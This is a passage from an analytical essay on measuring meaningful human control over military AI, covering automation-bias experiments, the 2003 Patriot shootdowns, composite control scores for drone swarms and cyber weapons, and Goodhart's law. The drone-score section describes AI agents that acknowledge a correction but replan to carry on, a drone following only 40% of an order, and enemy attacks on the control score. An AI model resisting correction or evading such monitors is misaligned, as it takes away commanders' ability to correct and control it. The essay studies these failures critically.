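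The experiment also gives some support to a minimum level of trust, since people who distrust every machine cannot use good evidence about a particular one. Whether the system had been extensively tested made little difference to people with below-average trust in AI, but those with more trust followed a well-tested system more often than one still in testing.

But half of the advice was correct, so a changed answer was not necessarily a sign of automation bias. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, separated the two. In May 2025 they gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had been to university. The last three rows of the table cover only the easier rounds with AI advice, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to check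 the advice.

| | Public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Average trust in AI, from 0 to 1 | 0.59 | 0.61 |
| Correct answers in practice rounds | 52% | 77% |
| Rounds in which people switched to a wrong answer on AI advice | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| Estimated chance of following AI advice when it was wrong | 18.2% | 8.3% |
| Rounds counted as rejecting correct AI advice | 45.1% | 44.4% |

The cadets trusted AI about as much as the public did but followed bad advice less than half as often. A trust questionnaire would not have shown this difference, which is the one that matters most for control.

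Kahn and colleagues think that military education may explain the cadets' results, but they accept that they cannot prove it, because people were not assigned to West Point at random. The cadets were also better at recognising the aircraft, although the difference in results remained after a statistical adjustment for this. They took the survey three years after the public, when AI tools were far more familiar. All of them were students answering a survey, so the results may not hold for a tired crew under fire.

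The last row of the table is doubtful. The cadets played about 1,180 easier rounds and received AI advice in 44% of them, or about 520 rounds, almost exactly the number that Kahn and colleagues analysed. Roughly half of that advice was correct, so 229 rejections would mean that cadets turned down nearly nine out of ten correct recommendations. The count more likely includes many rounds in which the cadet had already given the right answer and kept it. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot fully separate distrust of the machine from confidence in one's own first answer. A military that adopted this measure as a threshold could penalise its most skilled operators for under-reliance.

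Cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser, whether AI or human, was described as well tested. This was sensible given the information they had, but in the experiment that adviser was wrong just as often as the other. When operators base their trust on a certificate, their trust is therefore only as well calibrated as the certificate is accurate. British commanders were misled in this way when they believed the M85's test results.

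People over-rely on advice much more often when they cannot check it. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024), participants saw a rapid series of images marked as containing enemies or civilians. They had to remember how one image had been marked and decide whether to fire a missile at it. A robot then agreed or disagreed with them at random. When it disagreed, participants changed their identification 58% of the time in a laboratory experiment with 135 people and 67% of the time in an online experiment with 423. In the laboratory, accuracy fell from 72% to 54% in the rounds where the robot disagreed.

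Participants never learned whether they had been right, so they had little chance to discover that the robot was guessing. It isn't foolish for someone who is unsure to take advice from an adviser whose record they don't know. But the robot told participants that it could make mistakes, and then contradicted them half the time. Holbrook and colleagues also note that their task did not resemble real military targeting and that future studies should include people with relevant expertise. The large gap between their results and the cadets' suggests that a pass mark for over-reliance would mean little unless it specified how difficult the advice was to check.

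Researchers have mostly surveyed more senior officers about trust rather than testing them. In *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023 about hypothetical AI systems for strategic decisions. The officers trusted a system more if it served non-lethal purposes, was more precise, left some control to humans and was subject to international oversight. Lushenko takes these reasonable preferences as evidence that soldiers do not defer to machines uncritically. But the officers never had to decide whether to accept specific advice, so the survey could not show whether they would notice bad advice.

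### Trust in a machine that shares one's priorities

All of these experiments depend on someone knowing the right answer. Experts disagree about the right answer in some military decisions, such as whom to treat first after an explosion. DARPA (2022), the Pentagon's research agency, announced a programme called In the Moment to study such cases. Its manager, Matt Turek, said in the announcement that the usual ways of evaluating AI require people to agree on the correct outcome. The programme instead measures how closely an algorithm's decisions match those of a trusted person, and whether a closer match makes people more willing to delegate to the algorithm.

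The researchers score people on attributes such as how much they favour patients from their own unit, or whether they would treat an attacker after a victim. They then set an algorithm to decide similarly. *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, by McVay, de Visser and colleagues, reports results from 64 US military medical staff, most of them combat medics. The staff tended to put more trust in algorithms that decided as they would, but the relationship was weak. The correlation was about 0.22, so alignment accounted for about 5% of the variation in trust.

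When the staff had to choose between an aligned algorithm and an unaligned one, they chose the aligned one 85% of the time. This is a stronger result, but the staff could choose only between algorithms, so it does not show whether they would rather make the decision themselves.

Britain's defence laboratory, Dstl, used the programme's methods in a trial with military medics in October 2025. According to Dstl's *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield*, the medics reviewed another "medic's" decisions and said whether they would delegate to that medic. They learned only afterwards that it was an AI. Hiding this kept prejudice for or against machines out of the measurement. However, an officer who launches an autonomous weapon will know that it is a machine, and should take into account that machines fail in different ways from people.

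A high alignment score does not necessarily satisfy the Delft philosophers' tracking condition, which requires a machine to respond to the moral reasons that matter in the circumstances. The machine may be responding to a person's reasons, but that person's priorities may be bad. The Geneva Conventions allow only urgent medical reasons to determine the order in which wounded people are treated. A medic who favours comrades might willingly delegate to an algorithm that does the same, and both would be breaking the rule. The programme's results are therefore better evidence of what makes people willing to hand over a decision than of whether they should. That question is becoming more pressing because the programme's second phase aims at delegation with the "human off the loop", according to *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action* by Kitware, one of the programme's contractors.

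### The Patriot shootdowns

In the early weeks of the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air-defence missiles shot down two friendly aircraft. They hit a British Tornado over Kuwait on 23 March, killing its pilot and navigator, and a US Navy F/A-18 on 2 April, killing its pilot.

The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) found that the Tornado was descending towards its base when the Patriot's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile coming straight towards the battery. The computer used very broad criteria that covered missiles from all over the world, and the Tornado's descent met them. The Patriot crew sent an electronic query that friendly aircraft should answer automatically, but the Tornado did not respond, probably because of a power failure that its own crew could not see. The Patriot crew had about a minute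 to decide. They followed their rules of engagement and fired in self-defence.

A person therefore made the decision, and had some time to think about it. In the Tornado case the crew launched the missile themselves, although Sharkey blames the shootdowns on systems that fire unless somebody vetoes them quickly. The crew lacked a reason to doubt the classification. The army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Their training covered generic threats, not the ones they would face in Iraq, and did not concentrate on recognising false alarms. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could not see the wider picture of the airspace. The inquiry thought that picture would probably have helped them recognise a friendly aircraft.

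Hawley (2017) attributes both shootdowns to a complex mix of human and machine failures. He is an engineering psychologist who led the US Army's efforts to improve Patriot operators' vigilance after the incidents. Horowitz and Kahn add that crews' established practice was to default to the automated settings. The US Army's own inquiry called for a reassessment of how much expertise such lethal systems require.

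A long enough minimum review time might have saved the Tornado. The British inquiry concluded that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. The crew had a minute, so they could have met a 20-second minimum, the length of some reviews reported in Gaza, and still fired when they did. A longer wait would have helped by giving the aircraft time to change course, but the crew would not have understood the computer any better. If the object had been a real anti-radiation missile, the same wait could have killed them.

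A required override rate, the share of the machine's recommendations that operators must reject, would have been even less useful. Suppose 100 of a system's 1,000 recommendations are wrong, and a crew rejects 100 at random to meet a 10% target. On average, the crew will catch ten of the errors and throw out 90 good recommendations. Its override rate will match the machine's error rate even though the crew has used no judgement. A crew facing its first false alarm in combat also has no meaningful override rate.

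Even a freeze-and-question test could have missed the problem. If an examiner had stopped the crew and asked what was approaching, they would have said an anti-radiation missile, which is what their screen showed. They would have failed only if the examiner had checked their answer against what was actually in the sky instead of the display.

### What imperfect tests can still do

The best reply to these objections is that a test can show that somebody has no understanding without measuring understanding precisely. An exam might ask an officer to predict which of two things the weapon will do in each of 20 scenarios, with a pass mark of 15. An officer who guesses would have about a 2% chance of passing, while one who can predict the weapon's behaviour 90% of the time would have about a 99% chance. The exam would be much worse at judging officers in between. Someone who is right 70% of the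 time would pass about two times in five, and a fair assessment of that officer would need more scenarios.

Such an exam is therefore useful as a minimum condition. It would keep an officer who cannot predict at all what the weapon will do from launching it. It would also be hard to pass on enthusiasm for the technology alone, whereas an enthusiastic officer could easily score well on a trust questionnaire.

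Before the war in Iraq, examiners who knew the Patriot's broad criteria could have tested crews the same way, including a few friendly aircraft that descended towards a base and did not answer the electronic query. If crews had fired at all of them, the test would have revealed a problem that trust scores and review times were unlikely to reveal. The system's design could also have been at fault, not just the crews. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) argues that the conditions for meaningful oversight are largely fixed by the time a weapon enters service, so its designers have to deal with weaknesses such as opacity. If nearly every crew fails the same question, it may be better to change the computer's criteria than to retrain the crews.

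## Can human control be expressed as a single score?

Error rates, exam results and limits on search time each describe one part of human control. A composite score combines several metrics into one number that a commander could monitor during a mission or a treaty could set a minimum for. Researchers have proposed one such score for groups of drones and another for cyber weapons. A different proposal uses information theory to calculate how much of an outcome comes from the human rather than the machine. Of the three, only this one is supported by experiments with people.

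### A live score for drones

*The Controllability Trap* (Sahoo, 2026) is about AI agents, which are systems built on language models that interpret orders in ordinary language, make plans and carry them out over long periods. Such an agent can fail in ways that a homing missile can't. For example, it can acknowledge a correction and then replan so that it carries on much as before. Sahoo identifies six failures of control and gives each a metric from 0 (no control) to 1 (full control).

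| Metric | How to calculate it | Alert if below |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretation | 1 minus the average distance between what operators meant by their orders and what the agent took them to mean | 0.7 |
| Correction | The change the agent made as a share of the change ordered, divided by a target value and capped at 1 | 0.6 |
| Agreement on facts | 1 minus the largest gap between the agent's and the operator's confidence in any key assessment, as a share of the largest gap allowed | 0.6 |
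| Irreversibility budget | The share left of the commander's allowance for actions that nobody can undo | 0.3 |
| Freshness | 1 minus the time since the operator last confirmed the agent's state, as a share of the longest time allowed | 0.5 |
| Group coherence | The share of agents that respond correctly to test commands and are following their last orders | 0.7 |

The Control Quality Score is the lowest of the six, because Sahoo holds that control is only as good as its weakest part. It determines how much freedom the agents have:

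- above 0.8, they continue the mission normally;
- from 0.6 to 0.8, operators check on them more often;
- from 0.4 to 0.6, they may take only reversible actions;
- from 0.2 to 0.4, they may only protect themselves and hold position, unless a person authorises each action;
- below 0.2, they go into a preset safe state, such as returning to base.

Separate software enforces these restrictions, so an agent cannot reason its way around them. The software also sends the agents "control probes", trivial orders that look like routine ones, such as turning a secondary sensor slightly. An agent that starts to ignore these probes may soon ignore important orders.

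Sahoo illustrates the score with an invented mission in which eight drones watch a river crossing. The score starts at 0.92. After 23 minutes, an enemy feeds in false sensor data that suggests a valuable target nearby, and three drones treat the data as genuine. The gap between their confidence and the operator's lowers the score to 0.64. Five minutes later, the commander orders the drones to disregard the target. Two comply, but the third acknowledges the order and moves only 40% of its sensor time elsewhere. The score falls to 0.58, which limits the whole group to reversible actions. The commander then resets the third drone's estimates about the target and has it rebuild them from trusted sources. The score recovers to 0.71 by minute 33 and 0.86 by minute 45.

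### What the arithmetic hides

The third drone made only 40% of the change that the commander ordered, a shortfall that the correction metric is supposed to detect. Yet the metric is 0.67, above its alert level of 0.6, because Sahoo divides 0.40 by a target of 0.6. Sahoo nevertheless says it fell below the alert level. With that target, a drone would trigger the alert only if it made less than 36% of the ordered change, and a drone that made 60% of every ordered change would get a perfect score. The overall score fell to 0.58 only because the metric for agreement on facts happened to be low at the time.

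At the start of the mission and again at minute 33, the correction metric equals the raw share of the change made, so the target there must be 1. If Sahoo had also divided by 1 at minute 28, the metric and the overall score would both have been 0.40. That is on the border of the level at which a person must authorise every action, and a drone that made slightly less of the correction would have crossed it. The 0.6 used at minute 28 seems to come from Sahoo's certification tests, in which an agent must make at least 60% of a moderate correction and 90% of a large one, such as aborting the mission. Comparing a drone with a pass mark is reasonable, but dividing by the pass mark gives a full score of 1 to a drone that only just passes.

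The result also depends on how the software combines the drones' figures. The 40% figure is for one drone. The three drones that had accepted the false data made an average of 80% of the ordered change, which would not cause concern. Sahoo doesn't specify which figure the score should use.

The irreversibility budget has a different problem. Commanders set a budget because they expect the drones to use some of it. But since the lowest metric determines the overall score, a drone that has used more than 40% of its budget may no longer take any irreversible action, even though the budget's own alert would not sound until 70% was gone. Each drone in the scenario has a budget of 5 points, so it can use only about 2. A drone also can't regain points. The share remaining was 0.71 at minute 33, and the overall score can't exceed that share, so the final score of 0.86 is possible only if the commander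 topped up the budget. Sahoo doesn't mention a top-up. It may be sensible, but it would raise the score without improving human control over the drones.

Sahoo could fix most of these problems by rewriting a few definitions. A harder problem is that no metric compares the operator's beliefs with reality. The metric for agreement on facts is perfect when the operator and the agent are equally confident in the same mistake. The Patriot crew that shot down the British Tornado agreed with its computer in this way. An operator who copied the machine's confidence would do very well on this metric, so automation bias would raise the score.

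### Attacks on the score itself

An enemy who knows how the score works can attack it. Sahoo calls this "denial-of-governance" and describes several methods. The enemy could feed in odd data to lower the metrics, so that the drones lose autonomy unnecessarily. They could fake evidence that a reliable sensor is compromised, which could lead the commander to erase true beliefs. They could also make healthy drones look abnormal, so that the system isolates them and breaks up the group. The river scenario is close to an example, since some false sensor data was enough to put eight drones into restricted mode for about five minutes. The minimum rule makes such attacks easier because the enemy has to lower only one metric.

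These attacks all lower the score, but an enemy might gain more by keeping it high. If the same false data misled both the operator and the drones, their assessments of the target would match, and the metric that fell first in the scenario would not have changed.

Sahoo suggests defending against such attacks by varying the thresholds at random within approved ranges, keeping them secret and including the attacks in tests. Sahoo also recommends that states standardise the metrics internationally so that they can assess one another and verify treaties. This is hard to combine with secrecy, because an inspector can't check compliance with a threshold that a state hides and keeps changing. States could perhaps publish the approved range and hide only the value in use, although the bottom of that range would then be the real standard.

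Sahoo does not report testing the score with real or simulated agents, and accepts that all six metrics still need to be calibrated against evidence. The interpretation metric also requires a way to measure the distance between two meanings, and Sahoo lists this as an unsolved problem.

### A weighted score for cyber weapons

Nayak, Malik and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms*, deal with software that a state releases into computer networks and that then chooses its own targets and actions. They score the state's control over it from 0 to 1 on five dimensions, each with a weight:

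- Understand (0.25): how well the state has analysed the system's behaviour beforehand;
- Predict (0.25): how far it can list the targets in advance;
- Override (0.30): whether an operator can abort at any time;
- Time (0.10): how long people have between seeing an action and its becoming irreversible;
- Audit (0.10): whether logs survive and an outside body can review them.

The overall score is the weighted sum of the scores on these dimensions. Override has the largest weight because the EU's AI Act and ICRC guidance both stress the ability to stop a system. But Nayak and colleagues found no published study of how experts would weight the dimensions, and they call their own weights illustrative.

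Unlike Sahoo, they try to derive a cut-off from the law of war. They imagine a reference weapon that only just satisfies two rules, and use its score as the threshold. The rule against excessive civilian harm determines its override score, 1 − 1/*R*, where *R* is the lowest acceptable ratio of military advantage to harm. The rule that attackers must distinguish civilian from military targets determines the other four scores. Each of them equals π, the probability that the most civilian-looking target really is civilian. With their weights, the threshold is:

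0.70π + 0.30(1 − 1/*R*)

For *R* = 15 and π = 0.85, this gives 0.595 + 0.28 = 0.875. For a target that is certainly civilian, it gives 0.98.

Nayak and colleagues acknowledge that no court has adopted a ratio of 15. The campaign group Article 36 argued in 2013 that nobody can explain at what point civilian harm becomes excessive, yet this formula requires a number for that point. The steps from the legal rules to the scores are even harder to justify. A state plausibly needs more control when its targets are more likely to be civilian, but it doesn't follow that an 85% chance of a civilian target requires a score of 0.85 on audit, or that a ratio of 15 requires 0.93 on override.

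The formula would also let a weapon with perfect scores clear the 0.98 threshold for attacking a working hospital, even though the law forbids such an attack however good the attacker's control is. Nayak and colleagues claim that any weapon below the threshold must be worse than the reference weapon on at least one dimension, not that clearing the threshold proves compliance. Their claim is mathematically correct, so the threshold is a minimum condition for anyone who accepts the reference weapon.

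### A pass with a poor off switch

Nayak and colleagues give a counter-example to their own total. Suppose a weapon has perfect scores on everything except override, where it gets 0.60. On their scale, 0.50 describes an abort command that depends on a channel that may be unavailable when the operator needs it, so 0.60 is only a little better. The reference weapon has 0.93. The total is:

0.25 + 0.25 + (0.30 × 0.60) + 0.10 + 0.10 = 0.88

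The weapon passes, and the weights allow worse cases. A weapon that leaves no log but is otherwise perfect would score 0.90. So would one whose only flaw is that its damage is irreversible by the time anybody can see it. Its off switch would earn full marks for always being available, even though nobody could use it in time. A weighted sum cannot represent this dependence between dimensions because it gives credit for each one separately.

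Their remedy is to compare each dimension with the reference weapon as well as checking the total. This closes the gap but makes the total redundant, since a weapon that meets all five minimums also meets the overall threshold. Yet their proposed treaty language uses only the total. It would hold a state responsible for harm unless the weapon's score exceeded the threshold and the harm came from an action outside its programmed limits. The weapon with the poor off switch would meet the first condition.

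### How stable the weighted score is

Nayak and colleagues scored 11 cyber attacks that governments or security companies have attributed to states. The scores range from 0.19 to 0.66. Stuxnet, which targeted Iranian uranium centrifuges, gets 0.44, and NotPetya, which did about $10 billion of damage around the world in 2017, gets 0.23. They also scored a hypothetical defensive system with a legal review, detailed logs and a kill switch, which gets 0.91.

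They then varied their assumptions. With π at 0.85, the threshold stays between 0.86 and 0.89 as the weight on override goes from 0.15 to 0.45, and between 0.835 and 0.889 as *R* goes from 5 to 50. All 11 attacks would still fail with 0.2 added to each of their scores. The invented system's pass is much less secure, because the system would fail if each of its scores dropped by more than 0.035.

The result for the weapon with the poor off switch is even more sensitive to the weights. If the weight on override were 0.32 instead of 0.30, the weapon would score 0.872 and miss the threshold of 0.877. The formula therefore gives stable results for weapons that nobody would call well controlled, but not for weapons near the threshold. Manufacturers who design weapons to pass would probably produce many that score near it.

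Nayak and colleagues designed a panel of human experts to check the weights but did not convene it. As a partial check on the scoring, they had three separate copies of a language model score all 12 cases from the written criteria. The copies agreed closely (an intraclass correlation of 0.97, where 1 is perfect agreement). But they scored the real attacks 0.20 lower on average than the researchers had, and gave the invented system between 0.80 and 0.82, a clear fail. Copies of one model are likely to share the same biases, so their agreement is weak evidence that their scores were right. Nayak and colleagues accept the unfavourable result and conclude that nobody yet knows whether any usable system could pass.

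### The human's share of the outcome

Engineers at Tel Aviv University approach the problem differently. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, ask how much of what a human and a machine do together comes from the human alone. They call the answer the human's causal responsibility, and they argue that meaningful human control requires at least some of it. For a weapon that recommends attacks to an operator who has the final say, the measure is:

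share = *H*(*X*|*Y*) / *H*(*X*)

Here *X* is the operator's choice and *Y* is the machine's advice. *H*(*X*) is the entropy of the choice, which measures an observer's uncertainty about it. A choice between two equally likely options has an entropy of 1 bit, and a choice that is always the same has an entropy of 0. *H*(*X*|*Y*) is the uncertainty that remains once the observer knows the advice.

Suppose the machine advises "attack" and "hold" equally often, and the operator follows each 98% of the time. The operator's choices are also evenly split, so *H*(*X*) is 1 bit. The remaining uncertainty is −0.98 log₂ 0.98 − 0.02 log₂ 0.02, or about 0.14 bits, so the operator's share is about 14%. This is much larger than 2% because departures from the advice are rare, and rare events carry a lot of information. An operator who followed the advice 90% of the time would have a share of 47%.

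The share depends on how often the machine advises an attack, even when the operator's habits stay the same. If the machine advised an attack in one case in ten, and the operator still followed both kinds of advice 98% of the time, the share would rise from 14% to 27%. Anyone setting a minimum share would therefore have to state the conditions under which it is measured, as with an error rate.

Douer and Meyer use the model to predict what share a rational operator should have. They describe the human and the machine by their sensitivity, or how well each can tell targets from other objects. If the machine's sensitivity is more than twice the operator's, the predicted share is below 20%, and above three times it is close to zero. The operator could still overrule every recommendation but would seldom have a good reason to. This arrangement would still satisfy a law that required a person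 to approve each attack. This is the model's most useful result because it explains why Horowitz and Scharre's operator, who presses a button whenever a light comes on, has no real influence despite making the final decision.

A minimum share would be a strange requirement, however. The share falls when the machine gets better, so a government could raise it by installing a worse classifier. It also rises when the machine's designers and its operator disagree strongly about how bad each kind of mistake is. In one of Douer and Meyer's examples, such a disagreement raises the operator's share from under 10% to between 40% and 50%, although the machine is three times as sensitive. A high share can therefore reflect either independent judgement or a badly designed machine.

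### The operator who flips a coin

Now suppose the operator ignores the advice and flips a coin. An observer who knows the advice can predict the choice no better than one who doesn't, so the remaining uncertainty is the full 1 bit and the operator's share is 100%. An operator who always did the opposite of the advice would have a share of 0%, because the advice would determine the choice. If the operator refused every attack, both entropies would be zero, so the share would be undefined.

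Douer and Meyer's assumptions deal with part of this problem. They assume that the combined system has no internal noise, so any variation the machine doesn't explain must come from the human's own information and decisions. A coin flip is noise, so it violates this assumption. When they apply the model to weapons, they also assume a rational operator who knows how good the machine is. Such an operator would not flip a coin. Without any information of their own, they would follow a good machine, and their share would be near zero. The coin-flipper therefore doesn't count against Douer and Meyer's predictions.

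But an inspector who calculated the share from a log of real decisions could not assume that the operator was rational. Someone who flipped coins and an expert with excellent independent information could both get 100%. The calculation also works only if the operator's behaviour is stable over time, which is unlikely for people who are learning the job or getting tired.

The model's "unique" human contribution can also include information that depends on the machine. Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, point out that what remains after accounting for one source includes both the information that only the second source has and the information that appears only when the two are combined. Suppose a machine identifies a radar's type, and an operator knows which types the local airports use. Determining whether the radar is civilian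 requires both pieces of information, but Douer and Meyer's measure would credit the human with the whole of this joint contribution.

Another way to detect the coin-flipper is to look at consequences. *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) measures how much an action raises the probability of a bad outcome compared with some alternative. If the machine's advice is right 90% of the time, flipping a coin instead raises the chance of a mistake from 10% to 50%, so the coin-flipper is to blame for the 40-point increase. The result depends on the alternative chosen for comparison. Compared with an operator who had better information than the machine, a person who followed the advice would also be to blame.

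Douer and Meyer (2023), in *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems*, later added a measure of how reasonable a single decision was. It compares the expected value of the chosen action with that of the best one, given everything the person knew. In their example, a system reports a signal. The report alone would make a signal 72% likely, but the operator's own observation points strongly the other way, and together they make it only 8% likely. The operator rejects the report, but there was in fact a signal. The decision still gets the top score of 1 because it was the best choice on the evidence, while accepting the report would have scored almost 0. Someone who chose at random would get a low average score over many decisions.

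For a weapon, somebody would first have to put values on killing a civilian and on missing a target. The choice of units also affects the score, because the measure is a ratio of exponentials. In the example, rejecting is worth 7.6 points and accepting −8.4, a gap of 16, so accepting scores *e*^(−16), which is practically zero. Dividing all the values by ten would reduce the gap to 1.6 and raise the score for accepting to 0.20, even though the decision would be the same.

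### Tests with students

In *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, Douer and Meyer (2019) tested the share in two experiments with 90 students in total. The students judged from the length of a rectangle whether a factory product was defective, while a red or green light showed them a computer's opinion. The researchers made the rectangles harder to tell apart for some students than for others, and varied the quality of the computer's advice.

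| Rectangles | Computer's advice | Predicted human share | Measured human share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to tell apart | Poor | 87% | 85% |
| Easy to tell apart | Good | 47% | 60% |
| Hard to tell apart | Poor | 69% | 77% |
| Hard to tell apart | Good, but with many false alarms | 73% | 85% |
| Hard to tell apart | Good | 12% | 46% and 43% (two experiments) |

The correlation between predicted and measured shares was an impressive 0.98 across the six conditions. However, a correlation shows only that two sets of numbers rise and fall together, and both predictions in the last row were wrong by more than 30 percentage points.

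That row also matters most for weapons, because it describes people working with a machine that is much better than they are. These students overrated their own judgement and overruled the computer too often, which made them worse at telling good products from defective ones than the computer was alone. If a regulator had required a human share of at least 40%, they would have met the requirement through the same involvement that made their decisions worse.

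The task was simple, and most participants were engineering undergraduates who learned after every choice whether they had been right. Weapon operators often don't find out. The experiments also used the same formula for the predicted and the measured shares. They are therefore good evidence that the model can predict roughly how people use advice, but they did not test whether a larger share means better control.

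### Adding, multiplying or taking the lowest

Sahoo uses the lowest metric as the overall score, while Nayak and colleagues add theirs up. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) instead multiplies scores for an AI model's harmful motives, dangerous capabilities and ability to evade monitoring, on the view that loss of control requires all three. The table applies all three rules to four imaginary weapons, using Nayak and colleagues' five dimensions and weights.

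| Weapon | Weighted sum | Lowest score | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 on override, perfect otherwise | 0.88 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 0.88 on everything | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.53 |
| No audit log, perfect otherwise | 0.90 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.60 on everything | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.08 |

The weighted sum ranks the weapon without a log first, and the other two rules rank it last. The minimum doesn't distinguish a weapon with one weakness from a weapon that is mediocre in every way. The product does, but each added imperfect metric makes it smaller, so its cut-off would have to change each time.

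The minimum is also prone to false alarms. Suppose each of Sahoo's six metrics has a 5% chance of a falsely low reading at any one check, and the errors are independent. The chance that at least one of them lowers the overall score is 1 − 0.95⁶, or about 26%. A weighted sum reduces the effect of such errors, but also that of real failures.

An engineer who chooses between these rules takes a side, perhaps without noticing, in a disagreement about what control is. A sum fits Moyes's view that control accumulates, while a minimum fits Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracking and tracing conditions, because plenty of one cannot make up for a lack of the other.

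The cut-offs do not come from evidence either. Sahoo sets levels at 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 without justifying them, and the commander sets the irreversibility budget that feeds into the score. Nayak and colleagues derive their threshold from a formula, but they chose its weights and the value of *R* themselves. Douer and Meyer propose no cut-off and leave regulators and designers to decide how much performance to give up for more human involvement.

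All three proposals fail as definitions of control in the same way, because each can be satisfied in a case that hardly anyone would call human control. An operator who copies the machine's beliefs can have an excellent Control Quality Score, a cyber weapon that leaves no record of what it did can pass the weighted test, and a person who flips a coin can count as fully responsible on the entropy measure.

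### Where a score can help

A designer can compare two versions of a control room without a cut-off. In the student experiments, Douer and Meyer's model ranked the conditions nearly correctly even where its values were far off, so a designer could use it to spot a version that would leave the operator with almost nothing to contribute. Comparisons with a weighted score are safest when one system is better on every dimension. Nayak and colleagues' hypothetical defensive system scores higher than all 11 real attacks whatever the weights, because its worst score is higher than any attack's best score. When each system is better on some dimensions, the weights determine which scores higher overall, and the designer should check whether other reasonable weights would reverse the result.

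Scores can also serve as alarms. In Sahoo's scenario, the fall from 0.92 to 0.64 alerted the commander five minutes before a drone resisted an order. Such a warning would be useful even if nobody could explain what 0.64 means, as long as sharp falls usually came before trouble and didn't occur too often without it. The commander would need to see which metric had fallen, since false data and an overdue check call for different responses, so the six separate readings are at least as useful for this purpose as their minimum.

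Finally, writing down a formula exposes assumptions to criticism, whereas a bare claim that a weapon is under adequate control gives outsiders little specific to dispute. If a government says that its weapon scores 0.88 against a threshold of 0.875, outsiders can ask why *R* is 15, who scored the off switch and how a slightly different weight would change the result. But they can do this only if the government publishes the formula and the separate scores along with the total, and only while the scorers have no strong reason to aim for a pass.

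## When do metrics displace what they are meant to measure?

Once a score decides whether a weapon enters service or an officer gets promoted, people have a reason to aim for the score itself. The British economist Charles Goodhart observed in a 1975 article on monetary policy that a statistical relationship tends to break down when somebody relies on it for control. Goodhart's law is better known in a later wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Campbell's law, from the American psychologist Donald Campbell, is that the more a number matters for decisions, the more people will corrupt it and the more it will distort the activity it was supposed to monitor. Campbell's example was school tests, which can show fairly well what pupils have learned under ordinary teaching. When higher scores are the aim of teaching, they become a less reliable measure of learning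 and the teaching gets worse.

### Three ways a metric can fail

People often cite these laws when a metric fails, but metrics can fail for different reasons. Suppose an army requires officers to pass a written exam before they may launch a radar-hunting munition.

- The exam may be a poor proxy from the start. If it asks about the munition's weight and range, an officer can get full marks without knowing that it might attack an airport radar. Nobody has to cheat for this to happen.
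- A good exam may come apart from understanding under pressure. If a unit can't deploy until its officers pass, instructors will collect old questions and drill the answers.
- People may forget the goal and pursue the number. A commander who has watched an officer misjudge the munition in exercises may still choose that officer, because the officer has passed. Accounting researchers call this surrogation, and it can happen even when the exam is good and everyone sat it honestly.

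A better test would fix a poor proxy, and keeping its contents secret would make it harder to train for. Neither would help with a commander who has stopped asking what the test is for. The M85's record in Lebanon differed from its trial results largely because the trials were a poor proxy, since they were never much like a battlefield.

*Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory of AI agents, uses a finer list of four problems by David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant. The first is a proxy that is only loosely correlated with the goal, as when a basketball team picks its players on height alone. The second is pressure that pushes a system into a range where the proxy no longer tracks the goal, often with little warning. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarises the other two, which are adversaries who game the proxy and proxies that don't cause the goal,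 so raising the proxy may not affect the goal. All four concern the link between the number and the goal, so they don't cover surrogation, which is a change in what people care about.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, proved that the effect of optimizing a metric depends on how the discrepancy between goal and measure is distributed, and in particular on how common very large discrepancies are. They write the goal as *G* = *M* + *ξ*, where *M* is the measure and *ξ* is the discrepancy, and examine how *G* behaves in cases where *M* exceeds a cut-off, as that cut-off rises. In the weak form of Goodhart's law, increasing the measure further stops helping the goal, while in the strong form it harms the goal. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) extends the analysis and includes a case in which the measure stays informative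 and the goal keeps improving.

For example, suppose 1,000 officers sit the exam and 20 of them, who know nothing about the munition, have obtained the answers and score above 95. Of the other 980, half score above 60 but only ten score above 95. With a pass mark of 60, 510 officers pass and 4% of them cheated. With a pass mark of 95, 30 pass and two-thirds of them cheated, so on average those who pass know less than those who fail. A regulator who raised the pass mark because of doubts about the exam would make things worse. If the exam's only flaw were an error of a few points either way, a higher pass mark would select better officers.

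### The body count in Vietnam

In Normandy in 1944, American commanders could follow their progress on a map. Daddis (2009) explains in *No Sure Victory* that capturing territory and killing enemy soldiers both led towards victory there. Vietnam had no clear front lines, so the US Army needed other measures of progress. One was the body count, the number of enemy soldiers its operations had killed. In February 1966, Washington gave General William Westmoreland, the American commander there, the goal of wearing down enemy forces as fast as they could put men into the field.

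There is good evidence that officers inflated body counts. Frank Jones, of the US Army War College, describes a 1974 survey in which Douglas Kinnard, a retired brigadier general, sent questionnaires to 173 generals who had commanded in Vietnam. About 110 replied, and 61% of them said that body counts were "often inflated". According to one comment in History News Network's *In Praise of Douglas Kinnard*, many commanders filed false reports to keep their posts. Junior officers in a 1970 Army study, quoted in Wikipedia's *Vietnam War body count controversy*, described quotas and orders to recount until the total was high enough. These are opinions and recollections, but they come from people who had reason to defend the Army's record.

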